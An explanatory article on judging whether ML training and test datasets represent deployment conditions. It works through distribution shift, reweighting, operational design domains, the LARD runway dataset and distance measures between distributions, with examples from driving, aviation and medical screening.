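# Assessing whether training and evaluation datasets represent deployment conditions

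## What does it mean for a dataset to represent deployment conditions?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a pedestrian detector for a car, engineers collect street images, mark the people in them, and run a program that adjusts a model until its output agrees with the marks. Then they count the model's errors on other images. They can learn from that count how the detector might perform on real roads only if the images resemble the deployment conditions, meaning the inputs, users, equipment and surroundings in a system's real use, and how often each occurs.

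The question comes up when someone has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes safety cases as the most widely used way to show that a system meets its safety requirements. Much of the evidence for a learned component consists of test results, so the argument is weak if the test conditions were unlike those of the stated setting.

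### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. During training, they use the validation set to check that the model handles examples outside the training set and to choose settings such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is). They use the test set for the final measurement. In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, a set of recommendations by engineers from the rail, aerospace and car industries, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) tell developers to keep the test set secret until they have fully validated the model. They also warn that consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a careless split puts near-copies of the training images into the test set and makes the score too high.

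A clean split is still not enough. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains why in statistical terms. A loss function assigns a penalty to each answer. For the pedestrian detector, the penalty could be 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one. The average penalty over a dataset is the empirical risk, which here is the measured miss rate. Safety depends on the true risk, the average penalty over every case the system could meet, which nobody can compute because nobody has every case. The empirical risk approximates the true risk well when the test cases are independent random draws from the same joint distribution of inputs and correct answers as the cases in deployment.

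Developers often take for granted that their dataset represents deployment conditions. Hodge and colleagues call this the "closed-world assumption". When it is false, collecting more of the same data does not fix the problem. For example, ten times as many daytime images give a more precise estimate of daytime performance, but they do not measure performance at night.

### A detector tested by day and used at night

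Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night. Suppose also that night images hold as many pedestrians, on average, as day images. If 10% of the test images show night scenes, the measured miss rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%.

The cars that carry the detector do 40% of their driving at night. Their miss rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.8%.

So the detector misses more than twice as many pedestrians in use as the test result suggests. The whole error arises because the mix of lighting conditions in use differs from the mix in the test. The labels and counts were correct, and the detector performs in each kind of light exactly as it did in the test.

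The gap between day and night can be much wider than in this example. *AegisBench* (2026) audits detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images. Its researchers ran one trained detector, with its settings unchanged, on the 300 darkest images of a separate public drone dataset, after confirming by eye that each showed dusk or night. The detector found 2 of the 759 people in them. Those images differed from the training images in more than their light, so darkness may not explain the entire drop in performance, but the same detector did about as badly on artificially darkened images. A single average over day and night would hide a result like this, which is a good reason to report each condition separately. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) scores detectors trained only on daytime images separately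 on day and night images, and measures the difference.

### Proportions, coverage and relevance

Cappi and colleagues use a definition from statistics, in which a sample is representative of a population if it contains the population's key characteristics in similar proportions. For machine learning, the population is every observation that could occur in the domain where the system operates. The detector's test set is not representative by this definition, because only 10% of its images were taken at night, while 40% of the driving happens at night.

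ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, is worded more loosely. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) quotes the wording: the distribution of the data "corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured", and the data are "free of biases". "Environment" could mean the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work safely, or the target operational domain (TOD), the conditions that actually occur where people will use it. Whether data are biased also depends on the task. Cappi and colleagues imagine a set of pet photographs in which every cat has a food bowl and no dog does. This is a serious bias for a model that has to tell cats from dogs, but not for one that has to recognise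 animals that are eating.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists completeness as a separate property. A dataset is complete if every relevant condition, or combination of conditions, appears in it at least once. The detector's test set is complete with respect to day and night because it has some images of each. It would be incomplete if it had no images of dusk.

Proportionality and completeness do not guarantee each other. If a pedestrian lying in the road at night appears in one of every 10,000 images, a proportional sample of 1,000 images would most likely contain no such case. A dataset with one image of every conceivable condition would be complete, but it would greatly overrepresent rare conditions.

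Writers do not always distinguish completeness from representativeness. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) defines a complete dataset as one that is representative of all foreseeable conditions, because strict completeness is not always possible. An aviation database is complete when it holds, for instance, every runway and taxiway at every airport in France, and an inspector can check that against a list. The possible inputs to a camera are infinite and cannot be listed, so a statistical criterion has to replace strict completeness. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Wrong proportions can often be corrected by arithmetic after the test, whereas a missing condition requires collecting more data.

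Hodge and colleagues consider training data relevant if none of it lies outside the intended ODD. Photographs of Chinese road signs, for example, are irrelevant to a car built for the European market, even if they are labelled accurately. They also ask for the data to be balanced, meaning that its distribution is appropriate to the purpose of training or testing. This distribution may be quite different from the one on the road.

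Representativeness is harder to assess than completeness or relevance because it requires comparing the dataset with deployment conditions whose true distribution is unknown. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing the population's distribution. In practice, developers compare their dataset with a reference distribution, the best available estimate of how often each condition occurs in deployment. For images, Delseny and colleagues conclude that no one can guarantee in advance that a dataset is representative, but engineers can detect some of the cases where it is not.

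### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Changes in different parts of the joint distribution of the input x and the correct answer y have different consequences for a test result.

**Change in the inputs.** In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x), the correct answer for a given input, stays as it was. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night: a pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian. The change can be much less visible than nightfall. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on scans from British screening services. It flagged 10.9% of cases from a newer X-ray machine and 6.3%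 of cases from an older machine by the same manufacturer. (Each machine imaged different women, so the hardware may not be the only cause.)

The same team then ran the system silently at two London services in 2023, with the threshold for flagging a case set on data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of cases at one service and 12.3% at the other, both above the target, and the team had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. Although the shift made the old threshold unsuitable, the system still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking).

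**The frequency of each outcome**, p(y), can change while the inputs that go with each outcome, p(x | y), stay the same. Hodge and colleagues call this label shift; the usual name in medicine is prevalence shift. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to detect early cancerous changes in endoscopy images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. About one image in eight in the full test set showed a lesion. With the best entry set to catch 90% of the lesions, 32% of the images it flagged contained one. When the organisers resampled the test set to 100 normal images per lesion, closer to what doctors see in routine surveillance, the figure fell to 3.5%.

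The 32% figure implies that the detector raises a false alarm on about 27% of normal images. With 100 normal images and one lesion, that makes 27 false alarms for 0.9 true detections, so about 3% of the alarms are correct. Whether a mismatch matters depends partly on which metric one reports. The detection rate was 90% in both cases, so a report that gave only the share of lesions missed would have shown no change.

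In a **concept shift**, the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y | x), changes, so an answer that used to be right for an input can become wrong. The distribution of inputs, p(x), can stay the same. The usual example is a widely used American model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the review *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, COVID-19 altered the historic relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fevers that used to point to a bacterial infection now often had another cause.

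Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between the third week before and the third week after the first COVID-19 case, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The rise is not clear evidence of a concept shift. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards and so changed the model's inputs. Real shifts tend to mix input changes with concept shift, and an alert count cannot separate the two.

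### Oversampling on purpose

A test set that matches deployment exactly is often not the best one to build. If only 100 of the detector's 1,000 test pedestrians appear at night, the 8% night miss rate is based on eight misses and has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. For conditions rarer than night, the estimate becomes too imprecise to be useful. Developers therefore include dangerous conditions at higher rates than they occur in deployment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues construct an example of 1,600 driving scenarios in which they multiply the weight of adverse weather by 1.4, of urban roads by 1.3 and of night by 1.25. The night multiplier alone raises the share of night scenarios from 35% to about 40%.

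The raw average over such a set no longer estimates the miss rate in deployment, but reweighting by condition recovers it. The tester measures the miss rate in each condition, multiplies it by that condition's share of deployment, and adds up the products. Equivalently, the tester can weight each test case by its condition's share of deployment divided by that condition's share of the test set. With 10% night images, a night pedestrian counts 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 times and a day pedestrian 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 times. The nine day misses then count as 6 and the eight night misses as 32, for a total of 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%.

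| Night share of 1,000 test pedestrians | Misses by day | Misses at night | Raw miss rate | Reweighted to 40% night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 of 900 | 8 of 100 | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 6 of 600 | 32 of 400 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5 of 500 | 40 of 500 | 4.5% | 3.8% |

All three test sets lead to the same answer. The set with 50% night images has the most misleadingly pessimistic raw rate, but it also gives the best estimate of night performance, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Jaspers and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they resampled their lesion-rich test set to a 100 to 1 ratio. Enriching the set had given them thousands of lesions for measuring detection, but it had also inflated the share of alarms that were correct, and resampling removed that inflation.

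Reweighting works under three conditions, and each can fail:

- Every condition that occurs in deployment has to appear in the test set. No weight can rescue a condition with zero test cases, so completeness comes first.
- Someone has to know the deployment shares. If the cars do 60% of their driving at night, the true miss rate is 5.2%, and the careful correction to 3.8% is wrong.
- The miss rate within each condition has to be the same in the test as in use. If all the night images come from well-lit city streets and the cars drive on unlit country roads, the 8% is the wrong number to multiply. A concept shift breaks this condition too, because the correct answers themselves have changed.

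### Whether the training set must be representative too

Specialists disagree about whether training data, as well as test data, should have to be representative. The clearest record of this disagreement is the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, a group of engineers and researchers from companies such as Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railways who were trying to establish how a learned system could be certified. The paper describes a proposal to require representativeness only of the test set, and calls it "still very controversial within the working group".

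The proposal is based on the premise that representativeness is uncertain at best and sometimes impossible, as when a system has to classify images in an open environment. Because it is so hard to achieve, one might require it only for the measurement that demonstrates compliance, where there is no substitute. Cappi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the white paper, also see a benefit in unrepresentative training data, because some situations are harder, more critical, or more informative about the behaviour the model has to learn. For example, a developer may well want take-off and landing to fill a large part of the training set, even though they take up little of a flight.

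However, Delseny and colleagues name two risks of dropping the requirement. Developers may discover only at the final test that their training data were weak, when starting again is expensive. Removing one level of verification also increases the overall risk. An earlier version of the dataset standard, quoted by Picard and colleagues, required the training data to be representative so that the model would capture the expected behaviour correctly. The version by Cappi and colleagues dropped strict proportions for training data but still required the data to cover as much as possible of what the system will encounter. The white paper lists the matter as an open challenge.

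The two camps are closer than the word "controversial" suggests, and they disagree mostly about who has to give reasons. Even the strict version allowed unequal proportions if the developers justified them, for instance to push the system towards safety.

The endoscopy competition has some evidence for each side. The winning team trained with a sampler that showed the model lesions far more often than they occur in a clinic, then recalibrated its output for a ratio of 100 to 1 to undo the effect. The distorted proportions did no visible harm. Another team's model had an average AUC of 0.95 on held-back parts of the training data, which came from two Dutch hospitals, but an AUC of 0.77 on a separate development set. The team attributed the drop to differences in imaging conditions and between hospitals. This is the late discovery that critics of the proposal worry about, and it came from missing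 variety rather than wrong proportions.

That seems to favour the middle position, which requires coverage of both sets but matching proportions (or explicit weights) only of the test set. Rules about training data are useful because test sets have the fewest examples of rare conditions. In principle, a large enough representative test set would make such rules redundant, because every weakness in training would show up as errors. But if only two of the detector's 1,000 test pedestrians are out in heavy rain at night, a model that never saw such a scene in training could miss both and raise the overall miss rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Checking what the training set covers would reveal the gap directly.

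## How are deployment conditions specified?

Someone has to write down the conditions a dataset should cover before anyone can check whether it covers them. For automated driving, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published a standard way to do this, ISO 34503, for manufacturers, regulators, insurers and local governments. It separates the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain (TOD), and a dataset can represent one well and the other badly.

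### Design domain and target domain

The operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions a system is designed for, while the target operational domain (TOD) describes the conditions where it will run. A manufacturer can narrow the ODD by revising the specification, but this doesn't change the TOD, which depends on where the cars are deployed.

ISO allows either domain to contain the other, but its text is not quite consistent about which is normal. According to one passage, the TOD is often larger, but according to another, the ODD of any vehicle operating in a TOD can be expected to include the whole TOD. The passages are compatible if the first describes what usually happens and the second describes what a city should require before it admits the vehicles. The domains can also overlap only partly. For example, an ODD might include snow, which never falls in the city, but exclude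 the city's tram tracks. Where the TOD extends beyond the ODD, the standard calls for risk mitigation, such as a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

No list of deployment conditions will be exhaustive. In *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach*, a set of slides from the German Aerospace Center, Shakeri warns against defining an operational domain as the sum of the conditions that vehicles have experienced, because that leaves out unknown conditions.

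The choice of domain can greatly change a test result. Suppose the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector restricts its ODD to daylight. A test set of daytime images then represents the ODD, and the miss rate is 1%. But the cars still do 40% of their driving at night. If the detector stays on after dark, it misses 3.8% of all pedestrians, as before. If it switches off at dusk, then out of every 1,000 pedestrians it misses 6 of the 600 encountered by day and all 400 encountered at night, or 40.6% in total.

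All three figures are correct. The 1% figure is the one to use when arguing that the detector works as designed. Arguing that pedestrians on those roads are safe requires one of the other two figures, plus an account of who watches for people at night. If an assessment describes a dataset as "representative" without naming the domain, readers can't tell which argument it supports.

### Variables and levels

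To compare a dataset with either domain, engineers turn each condition into a variable with levels. ISO sorts the variables into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, particles in the air, illumination, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). It divides each of these further, splitting weather, for example, into temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall.

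Under the standard, an ODD that names a broad attribute includes everything under it, so a manufacturer that lists only "rainfall" is claiming that the car can handle heavy rain. A draft of the standard, ISO (2022), gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, and whose ODD must therefore state that limit. The draft also lets variables depend on one another. For example, a car might have a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

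The car's equipment fits less neatly into this scheme, and ISO covers the inside of the vehicle in an annex. For a dataset, though, the equipment matters as much as the weather. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers specify the country, weather, lighting and type of road for a driving dataset, and notes that the choice and placement of sensors determine the dataset's blind spots.

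An assessment can find only the gaps that its variables and levels allow it to express. Take the detector's 100 night-time test pedestrians, of whom it missed eight. Suppose 75 of them were on lit streets, where it missed three (4%), and 25 on unlit roads, where it missed five (20%). With the levels "day" and "night", the tester reweights to 40% night and gets 3.8%. But suppose half of the pedestrians whom the cars meet at night are on unlit roads. The night miss rate in use is then 12%, and the overall rate is

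0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 12% = 5.4%.

The data needed to see this were in the test set all along. Nobody had recorded whether the street lamps were on.

Crash statistics show a similar effect. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports earlier research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% but has a negligible effect on dark roads, where most of the fatal ones happen. An average can also hide differences between generations of equipment. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* summarises tests by the motoring organisation AAA, in which such systems avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025.

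Adding variables can reveal hidden problems, but every extra variable multiplies the number of combinations and leaves fewer test cases in each. The 20% above is already based on only 25 pedestrians.

### From landing limits to images: the LARD dataset

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public dataset for detecting runways from an approaching aircraft. Most of its images are synthetic, and the rest are hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used LARD to work through every step from an operational design domain (ODD) to a checked dataset, following draft aviation guidance.

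The specification starts with the aircraft's permitted positions, which form a cone extending from the runway. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away (about 150 m to 5.6 km), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side of the centreline. Yaw and roll must stay within 10 degrees, and the nose must be between level and 8 degrees down.

The team then narrowed this domain. An object detector cannot easily tell which of two parallel runways the pilot wants, so they allowed only one runway whose cone contains the aircraft. The runway had to be fully in view and carry the standard pattern of stripes at its start. Their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they also restricted the ODD to clear daylight. (A later extension added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can render both,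 but the published checks use the restricted domain.)

This last step removes a gap by changing the specification instead of the data. It is legitimate if the system will stay off in rain and darkness. However, the TOD still includes those conditions, and someone who reads only the final ODD would not learn that it was based on the limits of a piece of software.

Next came the translation into properties of images. Two matrices do the geometry: one converts a runway corner's position in the world into coordinates relative to the camera, and the other projects those onto the picture. For an object seen face-on, the result is roughly

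width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance.

A camera with a 60-degree field of view and images 1,024 pixels wide has a focal length of about 887 pixels. A runway 45 m wide therefore appears about 7 pixels wide from 3 nautical miles away and 43 pixels wide from half a nautical mile. This conversion turns a limit on distance into a limit on width in pixels, which one can check in the images.

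The team also proposed working with domain experts to sort the scene's visible features, which geometry does not cover. A runway must have its four-sided shape, a clear edge and its main markings. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the detector must work without them. Vegetation and mountains should not affect detection, and traffic signs or a central divider suggest that the "runway" is a motorway. If analysis shows that a trained detector relies on vegetation, the training data have biased it.

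Finally, the team set four data quality requirements and checked the dataset against them.

| Requirement | What it demands | Check | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Images like those from the camera in operation | Comparison of synthetic and real images left for future work | Open |
| Completeness | Coverage of the ODD | Plots of aircraft positions and a map of airports | Training positions span the cone; airports lie all around the world |
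| Representativeness | Full range of each parameter, in the specified distribution | Training set against test set, for position, shape and size of the runway in the image | Similar distributions, but few close-up runways |
| Accuracy | Correct, unambiguous labels | Corners computed by geometry for synthetic images | Precise labels; some real images may have hidden corners |

To check representativeness, Cappi and colleagues compared the training set with the test set, which they assumed faithfully represented the ODD. This check is weaker than it appears because the synthetic images in both sets came from the same generator. Agreement between the sets is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show how often real aircraft fly each part of the cone. Cappi and colleagues suggest building scenarios from records of real air traffic, which would help.

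The real images were hard to compare. Their runways appear towards the bottom right of the picture, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpit. The images also have no recorded distance, so the team used the time left until landing as a stand-in and could compare only the shapes of the two distributions.

Two years later, another group trying to use the dataset found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the landing cone (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). They attribute this to the difficulty of applying one definition of the ODD consistently. The earlier completeness check could not have shown whether all the images were inside the cone, because images can fill the cone while thousands more lie outside it.

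*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the first version, then revised the ODD itself. Sampling from the old cone had produced landings that no pilot would fly. The single-runway rule was a bigger problem, since airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic. In effect, the first LARD had represented an ODD that left out most of the TOD. The new version covers 260 busy airports and makes the limits depend on each other. For example, the aircraft may roll up to 30 degrees when it is far from the runway, but only 10 degrees when it is close. Positions are still drawn evenly within each range, so the dataset covers the domain but does not reflect how often each position occurs in real approaches.

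The new version also shows that where the boundary is drawn can change which detector scores higher. Bougacha and colleagues marked runways just outside the limits as "Extended ODD" and trained one detector without them as targets and another with them. They scored both on average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed and false detections. When they counted only runways inside the ODD as correct, the first detector scored 0.70 and the second 0.63. When they rescored the same outputs and counted the Extended ODD runways as well, the first scored 0.65 and the second 0.69.

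### The same sensors and the same processing

The 2020 dataset standard by Cappi and colleagues requires developers to collect data with equipment and processing as close as possible to those used in operation. For a camera, that includes the lens, settings, resolution, frame rate and any compression. Otherwise, images captured in operation may be distorted relative to the training images, even when the scene is familiar.

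When the chains differ, the standard asks developers to identify each difference and estimate its effect on the data. Some differences are easy to remove. If the collection camera has a higher resolution than the one in the car, the developer can reduce the images to match, and should record having done so. If its resolution is lower, the developer cannot restore the missing detail. For differences that remain, the developer can record the same scenes through both chains and compare the model's errors. Validation of the complete system should use the actual equipment, whatever the training data were. The obligation continues after release, because the chains may differ again if an operator fits a new sensor.

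Neither part of LARD meets this rule. The intended system has a camera in the aircraft's nose, but the synthetic images don't come from a camera, and the real ones come from YouTube videos, many apparently filmed from inside the cockpit. The real images are therefore not necessarily better evidence about this system than the synthetic ones, because they also differ from its future input, though in other ways.

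Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same landing approaches with five tools and trained a detector on each tool's images. The detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other tool. Training on all five sources gave the best average. This is a good reason to mix sources, but if a detector trained on one simulator's images does poorly on another's, its score on synthetic images is also poor evidence of how it would perform on an aircraft. Every image in this comparison was synthetic, so it doesn't show how well any of the detectors would do with a real camera.

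### Tracing in both directions

Under the dataset standard, developers should also be able to trace their datasets to the ODD, but the standard does not specify a method. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe's doctoral project at the Technical University of Ilmenau, presented in 2026, proposes one. Rabe describes an ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the system's own vehicle, some other road users or aircraft, and an environment such as "motorway, at least 500 lux". It also defines the possible positions, speeds and paths of everything that moves. Logical constraints remove impossible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway.

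A "support function" then assigns to each scenario s the set of data points that show it, which one can write as f(s). Three properties follow:

- Completeness: every f(s) contains at least one data point.
- Sufficient support: every f(s) contains at least a required minimum.
- Support distribution: the sizes of the sets f(s) represent the ODD without bias.

Engineers first describe the operational design domain (ODD) in ordinary language, break it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and write it formally as scenarios. They then examine the dataset along the same dimensions, remove data not needed for the ODD, and collect what is missing.

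Following the function from scenarios to data shows which conditions are missing, and following it in reverse shows which data belong to no scenario. The reverse check would have found 4,344 such images in LARD's training set before anyone trained on them.

Evidence for the method is still limited. Rabe claims in the abstract that it can shrink a dataset substantially while preserving performance, but the paper lists measurements on standard driving datasets among its next steps. Pruning may also reduce performance near the ODD boundary. In the LARD 2.0 experiment, the detector trained with near-boundary runways as targets found 95% of them, while the one trained without them as targets found 57%. An aircraft that drifts slightly out of its cone needs the detector trained with these targets. For training data, it seems wiser to label what lies outside the ODD than to delete it.

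### Do human descriptions capture what a network responds to?

Everything so far relies on conditions that people can name. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 safety conference SAFECOMP, Ryan and McDermid argue that this reliance is a mistake, or at least dangerous. An ODD works for a conventional machine because engineers design each part for a stated range, and because a human operator understands the surroundings much as the designers did. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, so its errors need not match human distinctions such as fog versus sunshine, and conditions that are hard for a driver may be easy for the network.

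Two researchers at the University of York show a photograph of street art that a detector labelled as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path each time. They argue that adding more edge cases to the human-written list fills only a few gaps and may create false confidence. They would instead examine the trained model to find the domain in which it works.

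Reflective clothing may be harder for an automatic braking system to handle than an engineer thinking in human terms would have expected. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) varied street lighting and pedestrians' clothes. According to Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*, the study used three 2023 car models and a mannequin dressed in white, in black, in black with reflective strips or in a highly reflective jacket. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that clothes that make people stand out to drivers may make them invisible to the braking system.

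The runway detector provides a more direct test. Dario and colleagues trained it on images inside the landing cone and ran it on 2,212 other images, counting a failure if the detector missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. Their figures imply that it failed on about 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, so the geometric part of the human-defined boundary hardly predicted failure. A monitor that used the network's internal values did better, as Ryan and McDermid would expect. About 38% of the images it rejected were failures.

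But the result reversed when the team degraded the images. Under heavy noise, the detector failed on 82% of them, and the monitor that used the network's internal values caught only about one in seventeen of those failures. A crude check on brightness, saturation and two other measurable image properties rejected every noisy image, including the 18% that the detector had handled correctly.

I think the best reply starts from how one gathers the data.

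If engineers draw test images at random from recordings of the cars in use, every property that affects the network appears at about its true rate, even if nobody has named it, and the measured average miss rate is correct within sampling error. The objection that a list of variables can omit such properties applies to datasets that people assemble by matching a list, such as LARD. Most developers have to work this way until there is a fleet to record.

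It is also hard to plan a deployment without describing conditions in human terms. Weather records and traffic counts can tell a developer how much darkness and rain to expect in a new city, but no such records exist for patterns of a model's internal values. A weakness also has to be described before an operator can act on it, for example by keeping a car off the road at night. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports that an automatic search method called Spotlight isolated 4,050 photographs of faces on which a classifier was wrong 92% of the time, compared with 1.5% outside the five worst groups. Spotlight does not describe what those photographs have in common, so an operator would not know which conditions to avoid.

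Ryan and McDermid accept much of this. Their procedure starts from a human-defined domain and ends with a refined description of it. They consider the translation between the two a substantial challenge and are unsure how feasible the whole approach is. The dispute is mostly about what to work on next. The clothing study suggests an answer, because the researchers exposed the weakness with an ordinary test in which clothing was a variable with four levels. To run it, they first needed the idea of listing clothing as a variable, and searching through the model's failures is one way to get such ideas.

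Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, combine the two approaches. They check which combinations of labelled conditions a test set contains, then which patterns of neuron activity it triggers, and add data where either is lacking. Detectors for stop signs and railway tracks scored worse on the enlarged test sets, which the authors take as a sign that the new data expose more defects. The drop is partly a result of their process, which favours new data that lower the score, but it still shows that the original test sets missed failures. A developer would have to repeat the search through the network after each retraining, because the new network may fail in different places. The list of labelled conditions can be reused, including any variables the last search added.

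## How is the gap between a dataset and deployment measured?

Once a team has chosen its variables and levels, it can describe a dataset as a list of shares, such as 90% day and 10% night, and deployment as another, such as 60% day and 40% night. To measure the gap, it has to reduce the two lists to one number. Different measures give results that differ more than one might expect, and all of them require a reference distribution that someone has to obtain.

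### Comparing two lists of shares

Write p for the share of each condition in the reference distribution and q for its share in the dataset.

**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the pedestrian detector, it is

½ × (|0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1|) = 0.30.

The total variation distance is also the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of conditions. If the miss rate within each condition is the same in the test as in use, the average miss rate in the test differs from the average in use by at most the total variation distance times the difference between the miss rates in the worst and best conditions. For the detector, that is 0.30 × (8% − 1%) = 2.1 percentage points, which equals the difference between the measured 1.7% and the true 3.8%. With more than two conditions, the error is usually smaller than this maximum.

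**KL divergence** adds up p × ln(p / q) over the conditions:

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 0.31.

Swapping p and q gives 0.23, so the direction has to be stated. With the reference first, as here, the measure is highly sensitive to conditions that are common in deployment and rare in the dataset. If the dataset had no night images, the result would be infinite. Programs avoid this by giving empty conditions a tiny share, but the result then depends on the share chosen. It is 4.9 if the share is one in a million and 2.1 if it is one in a thousand.

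**Jensen-Shannon divergence** avoids the problem by taking the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two (here 75% day and 25% night), then averaging the results. For the detector, it is 0.063. It is the same whichever distribution comes first and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

**The chi-squared test** works with counts. Among 1,000 test pedestrians, the reference distribution predicts 600 by day and 400 at night, and the test set has 900 and 100. The statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected:

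300² / 600 + 300² / 400 = 375.

With two conditions, the statistic for a random sample from the reference distribution exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects this dataset. But for a given mismatch in proportions, the statistic grows with the size of the sample. A set of ten pedestrians, nine of them recorded by day, scores 3.75 and passes, although ten is too few for the approximation behind the test, which usually requires an expected count of at least five in each condition. A set of 10,000 with 39% at night scores 4.2 and fails, even though it nearly matches the reference distribution.

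**Cramér's V**, in the form used for this comparison, divides the chi-squared statistic by the number of observations and takes the square root, which removes the effect of sample size. For the detector, V = √(375 / 1,000) = 0.61.

| Night share of 1,000 test pedestrians | Total variation | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-squared | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
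| 10% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.063 | 375 | 0.61 |
| 0% | 0.40 | infinite | 0.16 | 667 | 0.82 |

All these numbers depend on which levels are used. Suppose a new test set has the correct 40% night share but, as in the earlier street-lighting example, three quarters of its night pedestrians are on lit streets, while in deployment only half are. The total variation distance is 0 with the levels "day" and "night", but 0.10 with "day", "lit night" and "unlit night".

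*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests merging categories when checking training data because it makes the comparison less work. An engineer merges categories such as light green and dark green, adds up their reference probabilities, and then labels a random sample of the data using only the merged categories. Merging can never increase the total variation distance.

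### Where the reference distribution comes from

For the detector, the 40% night share could come from the logs of cars already on the road. Before launch there are no such logs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of learned systems to show that their data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, but leaves open how to choose it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose an order of preference. For each parameter of the operational design domain (ODD), engineers at the German Aerospace Center would use the first of these that is available:

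1. real-world data;
2. data from representative reference simulations;
3. a standard shape that physics makes plausible, such as a uniform or normal distribution;
4. expert knowledge or an existing standard for the field.

If they have none of the four, they mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further. In every case they record the source and their reasons.

The University of Warwick group led by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou names similar sources and adds public statistics such as traffic surveys and weather archives. These records describe everyone's driving, which may differ from that of one company's cars. They also tend to cover one variable at a time, even though rain, darkness and traffic depend on one another.

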